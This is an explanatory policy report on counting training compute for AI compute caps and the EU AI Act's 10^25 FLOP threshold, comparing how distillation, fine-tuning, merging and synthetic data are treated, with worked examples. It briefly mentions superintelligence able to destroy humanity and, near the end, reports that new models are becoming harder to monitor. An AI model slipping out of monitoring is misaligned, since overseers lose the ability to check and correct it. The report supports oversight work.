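# Counting training compute across distillation, fine-tuning and model merging when AI capabilities are banned

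## What a compute cap counts and what it can miss

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It entered regulation in October 2023, when US President Joe Biden signed an executive order (which President Donald Trump later revoked) that used training compute to select models for extra scrutiny. Some proposals would use it to enforce a capability ban, a prohibition on building AI above some level of ability, usually superintelligence (AI far more able than people at every kind of thinking). They would set a compute cap, a legal limit on how much training compute anyone may use to train a model.

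*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) offered a draft text modelled partly on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. A longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. In it, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid large training runs everywhere.

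A compute cap needs a rule for what counts toward the total. Developers usually build on existing models, which also took computation to train, sometimes far more than the run an inspector is examining.

### Why a ban on ability becomes a limit on computation

In their treaty, Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would rather limit AI's abilities directly, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained, and they think testing it afterwards is too late.

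*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the same reason for using compute in ordinary regulation: governments often learn what a system can do only after training, or even after its release. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, recounts that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations of training compute. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. They may be correct, but regulators often care more about whether a model gets the right answer.

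Training compute is easier to measure than capability. A developer has to plan a large run in advance because the chips cost so much. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, adds that an outsider such as a cloud provider can check how much computing took place without seeing the model's design. Compute is also empirically linked to ability. More training compute lowers a model's error in predicting text, and the pattern is regular enough that researchers call it a scaling law. The link to any single skill is much looser, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk".

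In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies compare models by another yardstick, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in his reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training and does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. It can therefore miss what reinforcement learning adds, much as a careless count of compute can.

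### Two ways to estimate training compute

Compute is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures its speed. One H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a large training run uses 10^25 FLOP or more.

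One estimate starts from the model itself:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that make up the model) and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The six has a simple origin. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for developers under the EU AI Act, works through a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

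6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Some models use only part of their network for each token. For these, P should include only the active parameters. The formula also leaves out some work that grows with the length of the texts, though this rarely matters much. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation.

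The other estimate starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, meaning the share of that peak which the chips actually reach. In language-model training U usually lies between 20% and 60%. The Commission's example is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours, which makes N · L equal to 200,000 × 3,600, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. With a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%:

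(7.2 × 10^8) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Erben and colleagues found that the hardware and parameter estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models for which both were possible. The hardware estimate covers everything that ran on the developer's chips, but it cannot separate one technique from another. It also leaves out computation on other people's machines, such as that used to generate outputs the developer buys from a rival's model. The parameter estimate can assign operations to each stage of training if the developer discloses the model's design and the size of its data.

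Neither formula specifies which runs to count in C. Someone has to decide that first, and the decision can change the total by far more than a factor of 1.4.

### How developers build on earlier models

Training a language model usually begins with pre-training, a long run in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. The result can serve as a base model, the starting point for further training. All later training is called post-training. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment, and they can resume from any of them.

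Pre-training took 90–99% of training compute when EU lawmakers were drafting the AI Act, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Erben and colleagues estimated that post-training took roughly 20% for R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training, the kind of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems in steps, was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and expected that it could soon make up most of the total.

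There are three common ways for one model to inherit from another.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Those outputs may be soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities for the possible next tokens. Soft labels show the student how the teacher ranks those tokens. The outputs may also be finished text, which is a form of synthetic data, meaning training data that a model generated.

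Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model's weights, often on a small, specialised set of examples and usually with far less computation than the original training took. In EU usage, a downstream modifier is someone other than the original developer who changes a model, by fine-tuning or another method.

Model merging combines the weights of two or more models into a single model, in the simplest case by averaging the corresponding weights. It needs little or no further training, so the merging step uses almost no compute.

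### Three ways to count

In each of these cases, a small final run can produce a capable model because most of the computation happened earlier, and an inspector who counted only that run would miss the rest. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition when its reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps, which took about a fifth of the compute used to pre-train its base model. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's o1 was built from the earlier GPT-4o, with extra training that took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, though part of that gain came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered, which is not training. Epoch AI adds that reasoning training works this well only on a strong base model.

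There is also no settled convention for counting training compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that published figures for "training compute" typically cover only the final pre-training run and leave out fine-tuning, while the EU's definition includes more. The possible rules fall into three basic types.

An own-run count includes only the compute used in the latest training run. A cumulative count adds earlier training of the same weights and, in some versions, the compute used to produce training data. A full-ancestry count also adds the compute used to train every teacher model.

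An invented example shows how much these counts can differ. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP by the first formula. The teacher then generates 1.5 trillion tokens of text. This needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so it takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The company trains a student with 20 billion parameters on that text, using 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, then fine-tunes it on another 100 billion tokens, using 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

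| Counting rule | What goes into the total | Training compute of the finished student |
|---|---|---|
| Own-run | Fine-tuning | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Cumulative, same weights only | Fine-tuning and the student's earlier training | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Cumulative, with data generation | The above, plus generating the text | 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Full-ancestry | The above, plus training the teacher | 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

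The top and bottom rows describe the same model, but the bottom count is almost 800 times the top one. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid the student only under the last of the four counts.

Each rule can mislead, even the one that gives the largest and seemingly safest figure. The own-run count equates the student with a model trained from scratch on 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would be far weaker. The full-ancestry count places the student slightly above its own teacher, although the student has a fifth of the parameters and was trained on a tenth of the text. No count of operations can establish how much of the teacher's ability reaches the student, which is an empirical question. The rules also require different records. An own-run count needs only the logs of one run, whereas a full-ancestry count may need figures from other companies, some of which have never published them.

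### Thresholds that trigger duties and thresholds that forbid

How precise a compute count must be depends on what happens to a developer who exceeds the threshold. Under the EU's rules, a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. If the count is too high, the developer of a harmless model does some unnecessary testing and paperwork. A count that is too low may let a risky model escape these duties for a while, but the regulator can still impose them on other grounds.

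*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* both recommend using compute as a first filter to show regulators where to look more closely. The former says that compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. A compute cap feeds directly into such a decision, because it bans any model whose training run exceeds the cap, whatever a closer look might have shown.

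Scher and colleagues accept that a compute cap is crude. They prefer one that is plainly too strict because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and they think a cap set too high could end in extinction. Their draft sets two thresholds. Developers must report runs above the lower one in advance and wait for approval, and runs above the higher one are illegal. They also want the cap to include a margin for progress in methods. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of around six each year, so a fixed cap allows stronger models over time.

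The counting rule still matters under a strict cap. The two formulas ordinarily disagree enough that a run could come out at 8 × 10^23 FLOP by one and 1.1 × 10^24 by the other. Under a cap of 10^24, the dispute would be over whether the model is legal, whereas under a duty threshold of the same size it would only be over whether to send in a form. The choice between counting rules matters even more, because it can change the total by a factor of hundreds. A ban that uses an own-run count could allow a very able model whose ability came almost entirely from earlier runs, while one that uses a full-ancestry count could outlaw a small translation program because its teacher was large.

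A regulator can impose a duty to test or report after training has finished, once the model's origins are known, but a ban has to take effect before the run starts because people can copy a finished model. The developer and the inspector therefore need to agree in advance on which earlier models count and how much compute each took.

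## How the EU AI Act counts cumulative compute

Developers who sell AI models in the EU already have to count training compute cumulatively. The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission has explained in some detail which earlier computation counts toward it. The threshold triggers duties rather than a prohibition, but the rules are useful to anyone drafting a compute cap because they explicitly cover distillation, fine-tuning and merging.

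The duties fall on providers, whether or not they are based in Europe. A provider is a person or organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

### The threshold in Article 51

Article 51 sets out when a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform a wide range of tasks, is classified as having "systemic risk", the potential for large-scale harm to health, security or society. A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

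Because capability is hard to judge before training, Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the cumulative amount of computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, until its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

A provider can dispute the presumption in the same notification. It must give evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model is less capable than the current leading models. Safeguards do not help its case, because the Commission considers that a model still poses the risks its safeguards are meant to manage. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The procedure still gives providers some protection when the compute count overstates a model's capabilities. A compute cap without this kind of appeal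 would need an accurate count from the start.

The meaning of "cumulative" comes from recital 111, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the Act that courts use to interpret its articles. Under the recital, the total includes the computation for any activity or method meant to make the model more capable before it is deployed. The recital gives fine-tuning, pre-training and the generation of synthetic data as examples.

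This rules out an own-run count, so a company that fine-tunes its model for a week cannot report only that week's computation. But under the recital, whether computation counts depends on what it was intended for, and much of an AI company's computation has several purposes at once. A company may sell a large model as a product and also use it to write training data for a smaller model and grade the smaller model's answers. The recital does not specify how much of the large model's training compute counts towards the smaller model's total.

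### From the consultation draft to the final guidelines

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, first proposed a way to count cumulative compute in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* in April 2025. The Commission published the final text, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on 18 July 2025. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines.

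The draft counted compute from activities that were part of training, such as pre-training and reinforcement learning, or that fed directly into it, such as synthetic data generation. It excluded work done before the large pre-training run, such as prototypes, small test runs and the search for good training settings. It also excluded methods that improve a finished model's answers without changing its weights.

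The AI Office acknowledged that providers may be unable to calculate the compute behind synthetic data that they bought or generated with another company's model. Developers often generate several answers and keep only the best, and a buyer may not know how many the seller threw away. The draft let providers make reasonable estimates in such cases if they documented their method. For models built from existing weights, the AI Office wanted the total to include the compute used to train the original models. It gave no instruction on counting the compute used to train a teacher model in distillation.

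In the final version, the European Commission replaced the boundary around training with a broader general rule that providers should account for "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". It then listed exceptions, including the training of distillation teachers and publicly accessible synthetic data. The draft had not distinguished between synthetic data that is publicly accessible and synthetic data that is not.

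The Commission's draft guidelines asked providers to estimate only their pre-training compute in advance, because they might not yet know the rest. The final guidelines ask for an estimate of the whole cumulative amount before the large pre-training run starts. If that estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the provider must keep tracking its compute for as long as the model exists, because later training could still take the model over the threshold. The final approach is closer to what a ban would need, since an inspector enforcing a cap would have to judge all the training a developer plans, not just the pre-training.

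### What goes into the total

An annex to the guidelines lists in detail what counts. It starts with computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, which covers pre-training, fine-tuning and every other stage in which training changes the model's weights. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so switching to a lower-precision format doesn't reduce a developer's count.

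If a provider trains on synthetic data that is not public, it adds the forward passes that generated the data to its cumulative compute, including those for samples it discarded. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find those 10.

When a provider merges or averages the weights of several models, or starts a new model from existing weights, the total includes the compute used to train those weights.

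The Commission also gives examples of computation that a provider need not count, and notes that the list may change as technology evolves:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data;
- tests that do not improve the model, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- work that helps only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research and failed experiments in generating data;
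- training the teachers used in distillation, which the Commission calls parent models;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning;
- repeating calculations to save memory, which adds operations without teaching the model anything further.

Discarded samples count because generating them was part of selecting the samples used to train the model. Failed experiments do not count because the model is not trained on anything they produce, although researchers may learn from them.

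To see how the list works near the threshold, suppose a company trains a student model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens. Some of those tokens come from a teacher model with 500 billion parameters, which the company had earlier trained on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 2 trillion tokens, of which the company keeps a quarter and publishes none.

| Item | Computation in FLOP | In the EU total? |
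|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the student | 6 × (10^11) × (1.2 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Generating the text it kept | 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^11) = 5 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Generating the text it discarded | 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Failed experiments | 1 × 10^24 | No |
| Training a reward model | 2 × 10^23 | No |
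| Training the teacher | 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 | No |

The total comes to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. Without the discarded text it would be 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the Act would not presume that the student has high-impact capabilities. Including the teacher's training, the largest item in the table, would make the total more than five times as high.

### The exception for teachers

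This exception is hard to reconcile with the general rule, because a teacher's training contributes to its student's capabilities. An untrained teacher would have no capabilities to transfer. The European Commission explains why it exempts public synthetic data, but the annex gives no reason for exempting teachers.

The wording of recital 111 may justify the exception. The recital covers activities intended to enhance "the model", and a company usually trains a large model for its own sake before using it to teach a smaller one. The teacher's training could therefore be read as intended to improve the teacher, even though the student later benefited. This reasoning fails when a teacher is trained only to produce a student, but the exception does not distinguish between the two cases.

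Another possible reason for the exception is that a provider training on the outputs of a rival's model may have no reliable figure for that model's training compute. However, the exception also covers providers that trained the teacher model themselves and know the figure exactly.

If a developer starts a small model from part of a larger model's weights, the larger model's training compute counts toward the small model's total. If the developer instead starts from random weights and trains the small model on the larger one's outputs, only the compute used to generate those outputs is added to the compute for training the small model. The two small models could be about equally capable even though their totals differ by a factor of ten or more.

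At least one law firm understood the guidelines differently. DLA Piper wrote in a note on the final text that the original model's training must be taken into account for distilled and quantised versions of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it takes fewer resources to run. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a rough indicator of whether a model is general-purpose, a question that comes before whether it poses systemic risk.

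For that indicator, the European Commission uses a narrower count, the "total amount of compute directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". This wording does not cover the compute used to train a teacher, which updated the teacher's parameters and not the student's. For the 10^25 threshold, the text explicitly allows providers to leave out "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" and the other items listed above.

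DLA Piper's reading works better for quantised models than for distilled ones. A quantised model contains the original's weights at lower precision, so the computation that trained the original also trained the quantised version, whereas a distilled model has its own weights. However, a separate passage in the guidelines mentions both techniques and gives the firm's conclusion some support on other grounds.

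### When a provider's versions count as one model

That passage, paragraph 23, concerns where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission says that distillation, quantisation and merging make this boundary hard to draw, so it interprets "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run. Anything the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, later develops from that run is part of the same model, whether before or after release.

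The draft divided a provider's work into more separate models than the final version does, because it counted another large pre-training run, or a large enough modification by the same provider, as a distinct model. The law firm Orrick (2025) compared the two versions in *EU Commission* and found that the final one applies the size test, set at one third, only to downstream modifiers.

Under paragraph 23, a distilled model may come under the heavier duties even if its own compute count, without the teacher's compute added, is low. Suppose a provider trains a large model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and distils it into a small one. If the small model belongs to the large one's lifecycle, it is a version of a model that has already crossed the threshold. The provider then has to include the small model in the large model's continuous risk assessment and keep the documentation up to date.

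The paragraph's scope is uncertain. If the small model started from random weights and had its own large pre-training run, the provider could argue that a new lifecycle began with that run. The draft would have directly supported that argument. The final text still ties the start of a lifecycle to the large pre-training run, but it also lists distillation as a technique that blurs the boundary.

The annex adds to the doubt by letting providers leave out a parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". This phrase may refer to a model that learns from its own earlier outputs, in which case it could simply prevent double counting. Or it may mean that a parent's training stays out of the sum even when parent and student count as a single model under paragraph 23.

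The difference matters when the parent is below the threshold. A teacher trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP are each below it, but if they are counted as one model, their total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is above it.

Paragraph 23 also covers only one provider's work. If a company trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of another company's model (the teacher), the student is not part of the other company's model lifecycle, so its compute total excludes the teacher's training. The same student could therefore face the heavier duties if the teacher's owner had trained it, but not if a competitor had. Under a compute cap with the same rule, the legality of a training run would depend on who owned the teacher.

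### A simpler test from outside experts

While the Commission was preparing the guidelines, its Joint Research Centre brought together 15 outside experts to advise on technical questions. Erben and colleagues' study of compute thresholds came out of that work and represents their own views. They argue that a counting rule should include computation by default and exempt it only on clear grounds, because no regulator can foresee every new training technique.

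Under one proposal for doubtful cases, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs for the model that depend on the model's current state.

AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why the second question is needed. Choosing a move through search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only parameter updates would therefore miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues include the search because it produced positions that suited the program's skill at that moment and would have been much less useful for training another program.

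The result is different for most of the data behind Tülu 405B, a language model from the research institute AllenAI. In a late stage of training, the developers used pairs of better and worse answers, written by several models and graded by another. Since the answers and grades could help train other models too, the study leaves out the compute used to produce them. It counts only Tülu's own training on the pairs and a pass through an earlier copy of Tülu for comparison. This took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with about 4 × 10^25 for the original model's training. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

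The study and the guidelines differ most over this kind of reusable data. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate it from the total. They point out that the data can be reused across training runs, much like human writing, and that an auditor would struggle to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote. They also do not want companies that generate their own data to have higher totals than companies that buy it. Under their rule, the hypothetical student model in the table would total 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU threshold.

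The study acknowledges that recital 111 names synthetic data generation, which makes excluding that compute difficult under the current Act. The Commission followed the recital for private synthetic data. The study and the Commission are closer on distillation, since the study would count the compute used to produce a teacher model's soft labels but not the compute used to train the teacher.

A developer can apply the study's test to a technique that no rule has named yet. But the test is based on whether the data depends on the student, and for a ban it would matter more how much ability the data carries. A very good set of worked solutions may be valuable because it can teach any model.

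### Allowing for error

Erben and colleagues propose that providers report both a hardware estimate and a parameter estimate, so that a large gap between the two could alert the regulator to an omission. The regulator would then combine the two estimates, a and b. Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean, √(ab), in the main text of their study, but the harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), in its annex.

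These averages are usually close, but the choice between them can determine whether a model exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose one method gives 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the other gives 1.19 × 10^25, which differ by a factor of 1.4, the average difference found between the methods. The geometric mean, about 1.006 × 10^25, is above the threshold, while the harmonic mean, about 9.92 × 10^24, is below it.

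To spare providers from tracking small items, the study would also let them certify that a group of techniques together used less than 20% of the total compute, without listing the compute for each. It sets the limit at 20% because that is slightly more than the error that remains after averaging the two estimates, and it treats this margin as harmless for a threshold meant to distinguish powers of ten. The regulator could still ask for details, because some late training methods use very little compute and can substantially improve particular skills.

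The European Commission lets a provider use any method that, in the provider's best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30%, but the provider must document its assumptions. The Commission did not adopt the double estimate or the 20% rule. The draft had mentioned only approximations, which it presumed valid if they changed the result by less than 5%. The Commission says it widened the margin because precise figures are hard to get, for example when training is not yet complete.

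With a margin of 30%, a reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could mean an actual figure anywhere between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. The whole range falls under the threshold only if the estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^24. A cap that allowed the same margin would have to specify whether the estimate or the top of its range must stay below the limit.

### Whether to raise the threshold

Erben and colleagues advise raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They think the threshold should identify roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models for the regulator to examine properly. The compute used to train notable models had been growing four- to fivefold each year. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000, and many of these would be older models that probably posed no systemic risk. They recommend reviewing the threshold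 twice a year.

This advice suits a threshold that a regulator uses to decide which models to examine. A cap would instead have to fall as training methods become more efficient. The paper acknowledges that such methods are a reason to lower the threshold, but argues against doing so because a lower figure would also catch many old models. It favours using the regulator's other powers against capable models that needed little compute.

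They also describe a development that would make compute thresholds useless. If companies stopped training larger base models and kept improving existing ones with post-training that uses little compute, abilities could rise a great deal while even a complete cumulative count barely grew. In 2025 they saw no sign of this happening.

Article 51(3) allows the Commission to change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission can more easily revise the list of compute that counts toward it, by amending its guidelines. It has promised to review the guidelines when experience, court rulings or technical change make this necessary. In May 2026 the Commission's page for the guidelines still had only the July 2025 text.

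### Models below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act and include benchmark results and the model's reach in the market.

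Designation by the Commission is the Act's main remedy for a student model whose compute count leaves out a powerful teacher. The heavier duties apply as soon as the provider learns of the decision. The provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider crossed the threshold and failed to report it. The duties then date from when the model qualified, and the provider may be fined.

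However, the Commission has to notice a model and gather evidence about it before designating it, which will often mean waiting until the model exists. A compute cap that copied the EU's exception for teacher models would need a comparable power to designate models before training, when there would be no test results to examine.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has only been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, and require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the power to evaluate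 extends to unreleased models.

The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 people just before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). This gives some support to Erben and colleagues' argument that the threshold should not cover more models than the regulator can examine.

The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises further questions that the Commission had sent to OpenAI and Anthropic by late November. The Commission asked how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

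Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including the ones about compute. The objection applies to almost every item in the cumulative count. An outsider might confirm from a data centre's records how long a large run lasted, but only the provider is likely to know how much text it generated and threw away, or which earlier weights it started from.

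## How ban proposals and US laws define the count

The EU counts most of the computation behind a model, and crossing its threshold only triggers duties. Of three drafts that would impose a compute cap, two count less than the EU does and one counts far more. In the United States, California and New York count later training of the same weights. New York also passed a clause on distillation, but removed it about three months after the governor signed it.

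### Limits on each run

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 limits the compute used in each training run. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, and requires approval in advance for any run above 10^22 FLOP. The Coalition Technical Body, which would administer the agreement, may change these figures. In an emergency its director can change them immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the agreement's Executive Council (initially just the United States and China) approves it.

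The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters through gradient-based or other methods of search or learning. Gradient-based methods, the standard for language models, adjust each parameter in the direction that reduces the model's error. The definition covers pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. The compute count is the higher of the raw number of operations and their equivalent in a 16-bit number format, so using a lower-precision format does not reduce the count.

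Scher and colleagues write in their overview of limiting "total training FLOP", but the operative articles compare each run's own compute with a limit and never add runs together. The limit is lower for post-training.

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because they expect models trained at that scale with current methods to be safe. The limit is slightly below the training compute of strong models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3, from which DeepSeek built R1, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, took about 5 × 10^24. The gap leaves only a little room for better methods. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a run at the limit would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year, which helps explain why the draft also restricts research into training methods.

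The approval threshold reflects the hardware private individuals might own. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. The draft requires any larger cluster to be in a monitored facility. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident, and a run near the cap would be impractically slow on a small unmonitored cluster.

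### Why post-training has its own limit

The lower limit for post-training is meant for models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and openly released the weights of many. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using those models but feasible to stop large modifications. The draft therefore counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, whatever the technique, so a developer could not claim the higher limit by resuming an old model's pre-training.

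This makes a large difference for R1. Scher and colleagues put its training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and Erben and colleagues estimated that roughly 20% of R1's compute was used for post-training. By these estimates, post-training used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the general limit but eight times the limit for post-training.

A simple cumulative cap would have prohibited even an hour of fine-tuning on these older models, because they all exceeded 10^24 FLOP before the agreement existed. The separate limit permits small adjustments, but it applies to each one separately rather than to their total.

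The wording is broader than this purpose requires. Post-training means any run after a model's pre-training, so the lower limit also applies to models that developers start training under the agreement. If a laboratory pre-trains a model with 10^23 FLOP and then uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the reinforcement learning is illegal, even though the total is only 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another laboratory could use 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP for pre-training and 9 × 10^22 FLOP for reinforcement learning. Both runs would be within their limits, although their total of 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP is more than three times the first laboratory's.

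### Teachers and merged weights in the same draft

The articles do not mention distillation or merging. Under the definition of a training run, training a teacher and training a student on its outputs are separate runs, and each has to stay within its own limit. Generating the teacher's outputs changes no parameters, so the compute it uses is not counted. The EU would count it unless the resulting data were public.

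This gap is larger because the draft allows existing models to stay in use. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of current AI services, including those that run on models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP. If a new model were trained on such a service's answers, the count would not include the older model's training compute.

Other controls in the draft could apply to distillation. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist. The Coalition Technical Body could keep distillation off the list or allow it only with certain teacher models. It may also examine checkpoints, test the finished model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. Another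 article restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds.

These powers might work well, but officials would have to decide how to treat teacher models, either case by case or by writing a rule later. The powers also apply only from 10^22 FLOP, so a student model below that level needs no approval, however large its teacher was.

Merging fits the definition even less well. Averaging two sets of weights involves no search or learning, so it is probably not a training run. A method that tries many mixtures and keeps the best might qualify as search, but only the compute for that search would count. The runs that produced the original models would remain separate.

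A companion version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superintelligence built with current techniques would cause human extinction. The draft has the same FLOP limits and definition of a training run, but a new international agency would administer it. Its article on training has no list of approved techniques, and it lets a developer go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days, unless the agency gives notice that it needs longer. This would give the agency less control over how developers train. Neither the definitions nor the article on training adds a teacher model's compute to its student's.

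### Counting everything that could have changed the model

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay against building AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once, has the broadest count. Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He proposes capping training compute and gives a method for calculating it in an appendix.

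The method starts from a "compute causal graph". For any output of a model, the graph contains every earlier computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. This includes the computation that produced the output, the training that set the model's weights and the work that prepared the training data. If another model wrote some of that data, the graph also includes the computations behind that model, and so on back through its ancestors. A model's training compute is the total for all the computations that went into making it.

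Aguirre applies this full-ancestry count to several common cases. For a model trained from scratch on human writing, the result is the figure developers customarily report. For a fine-tuned model, the total includes the base model's training, the fine-tuning and any computation used to prepare the fine-tuning data. For a distilled model, it includes the student's training and the training of the larger model that supplied data or other input.

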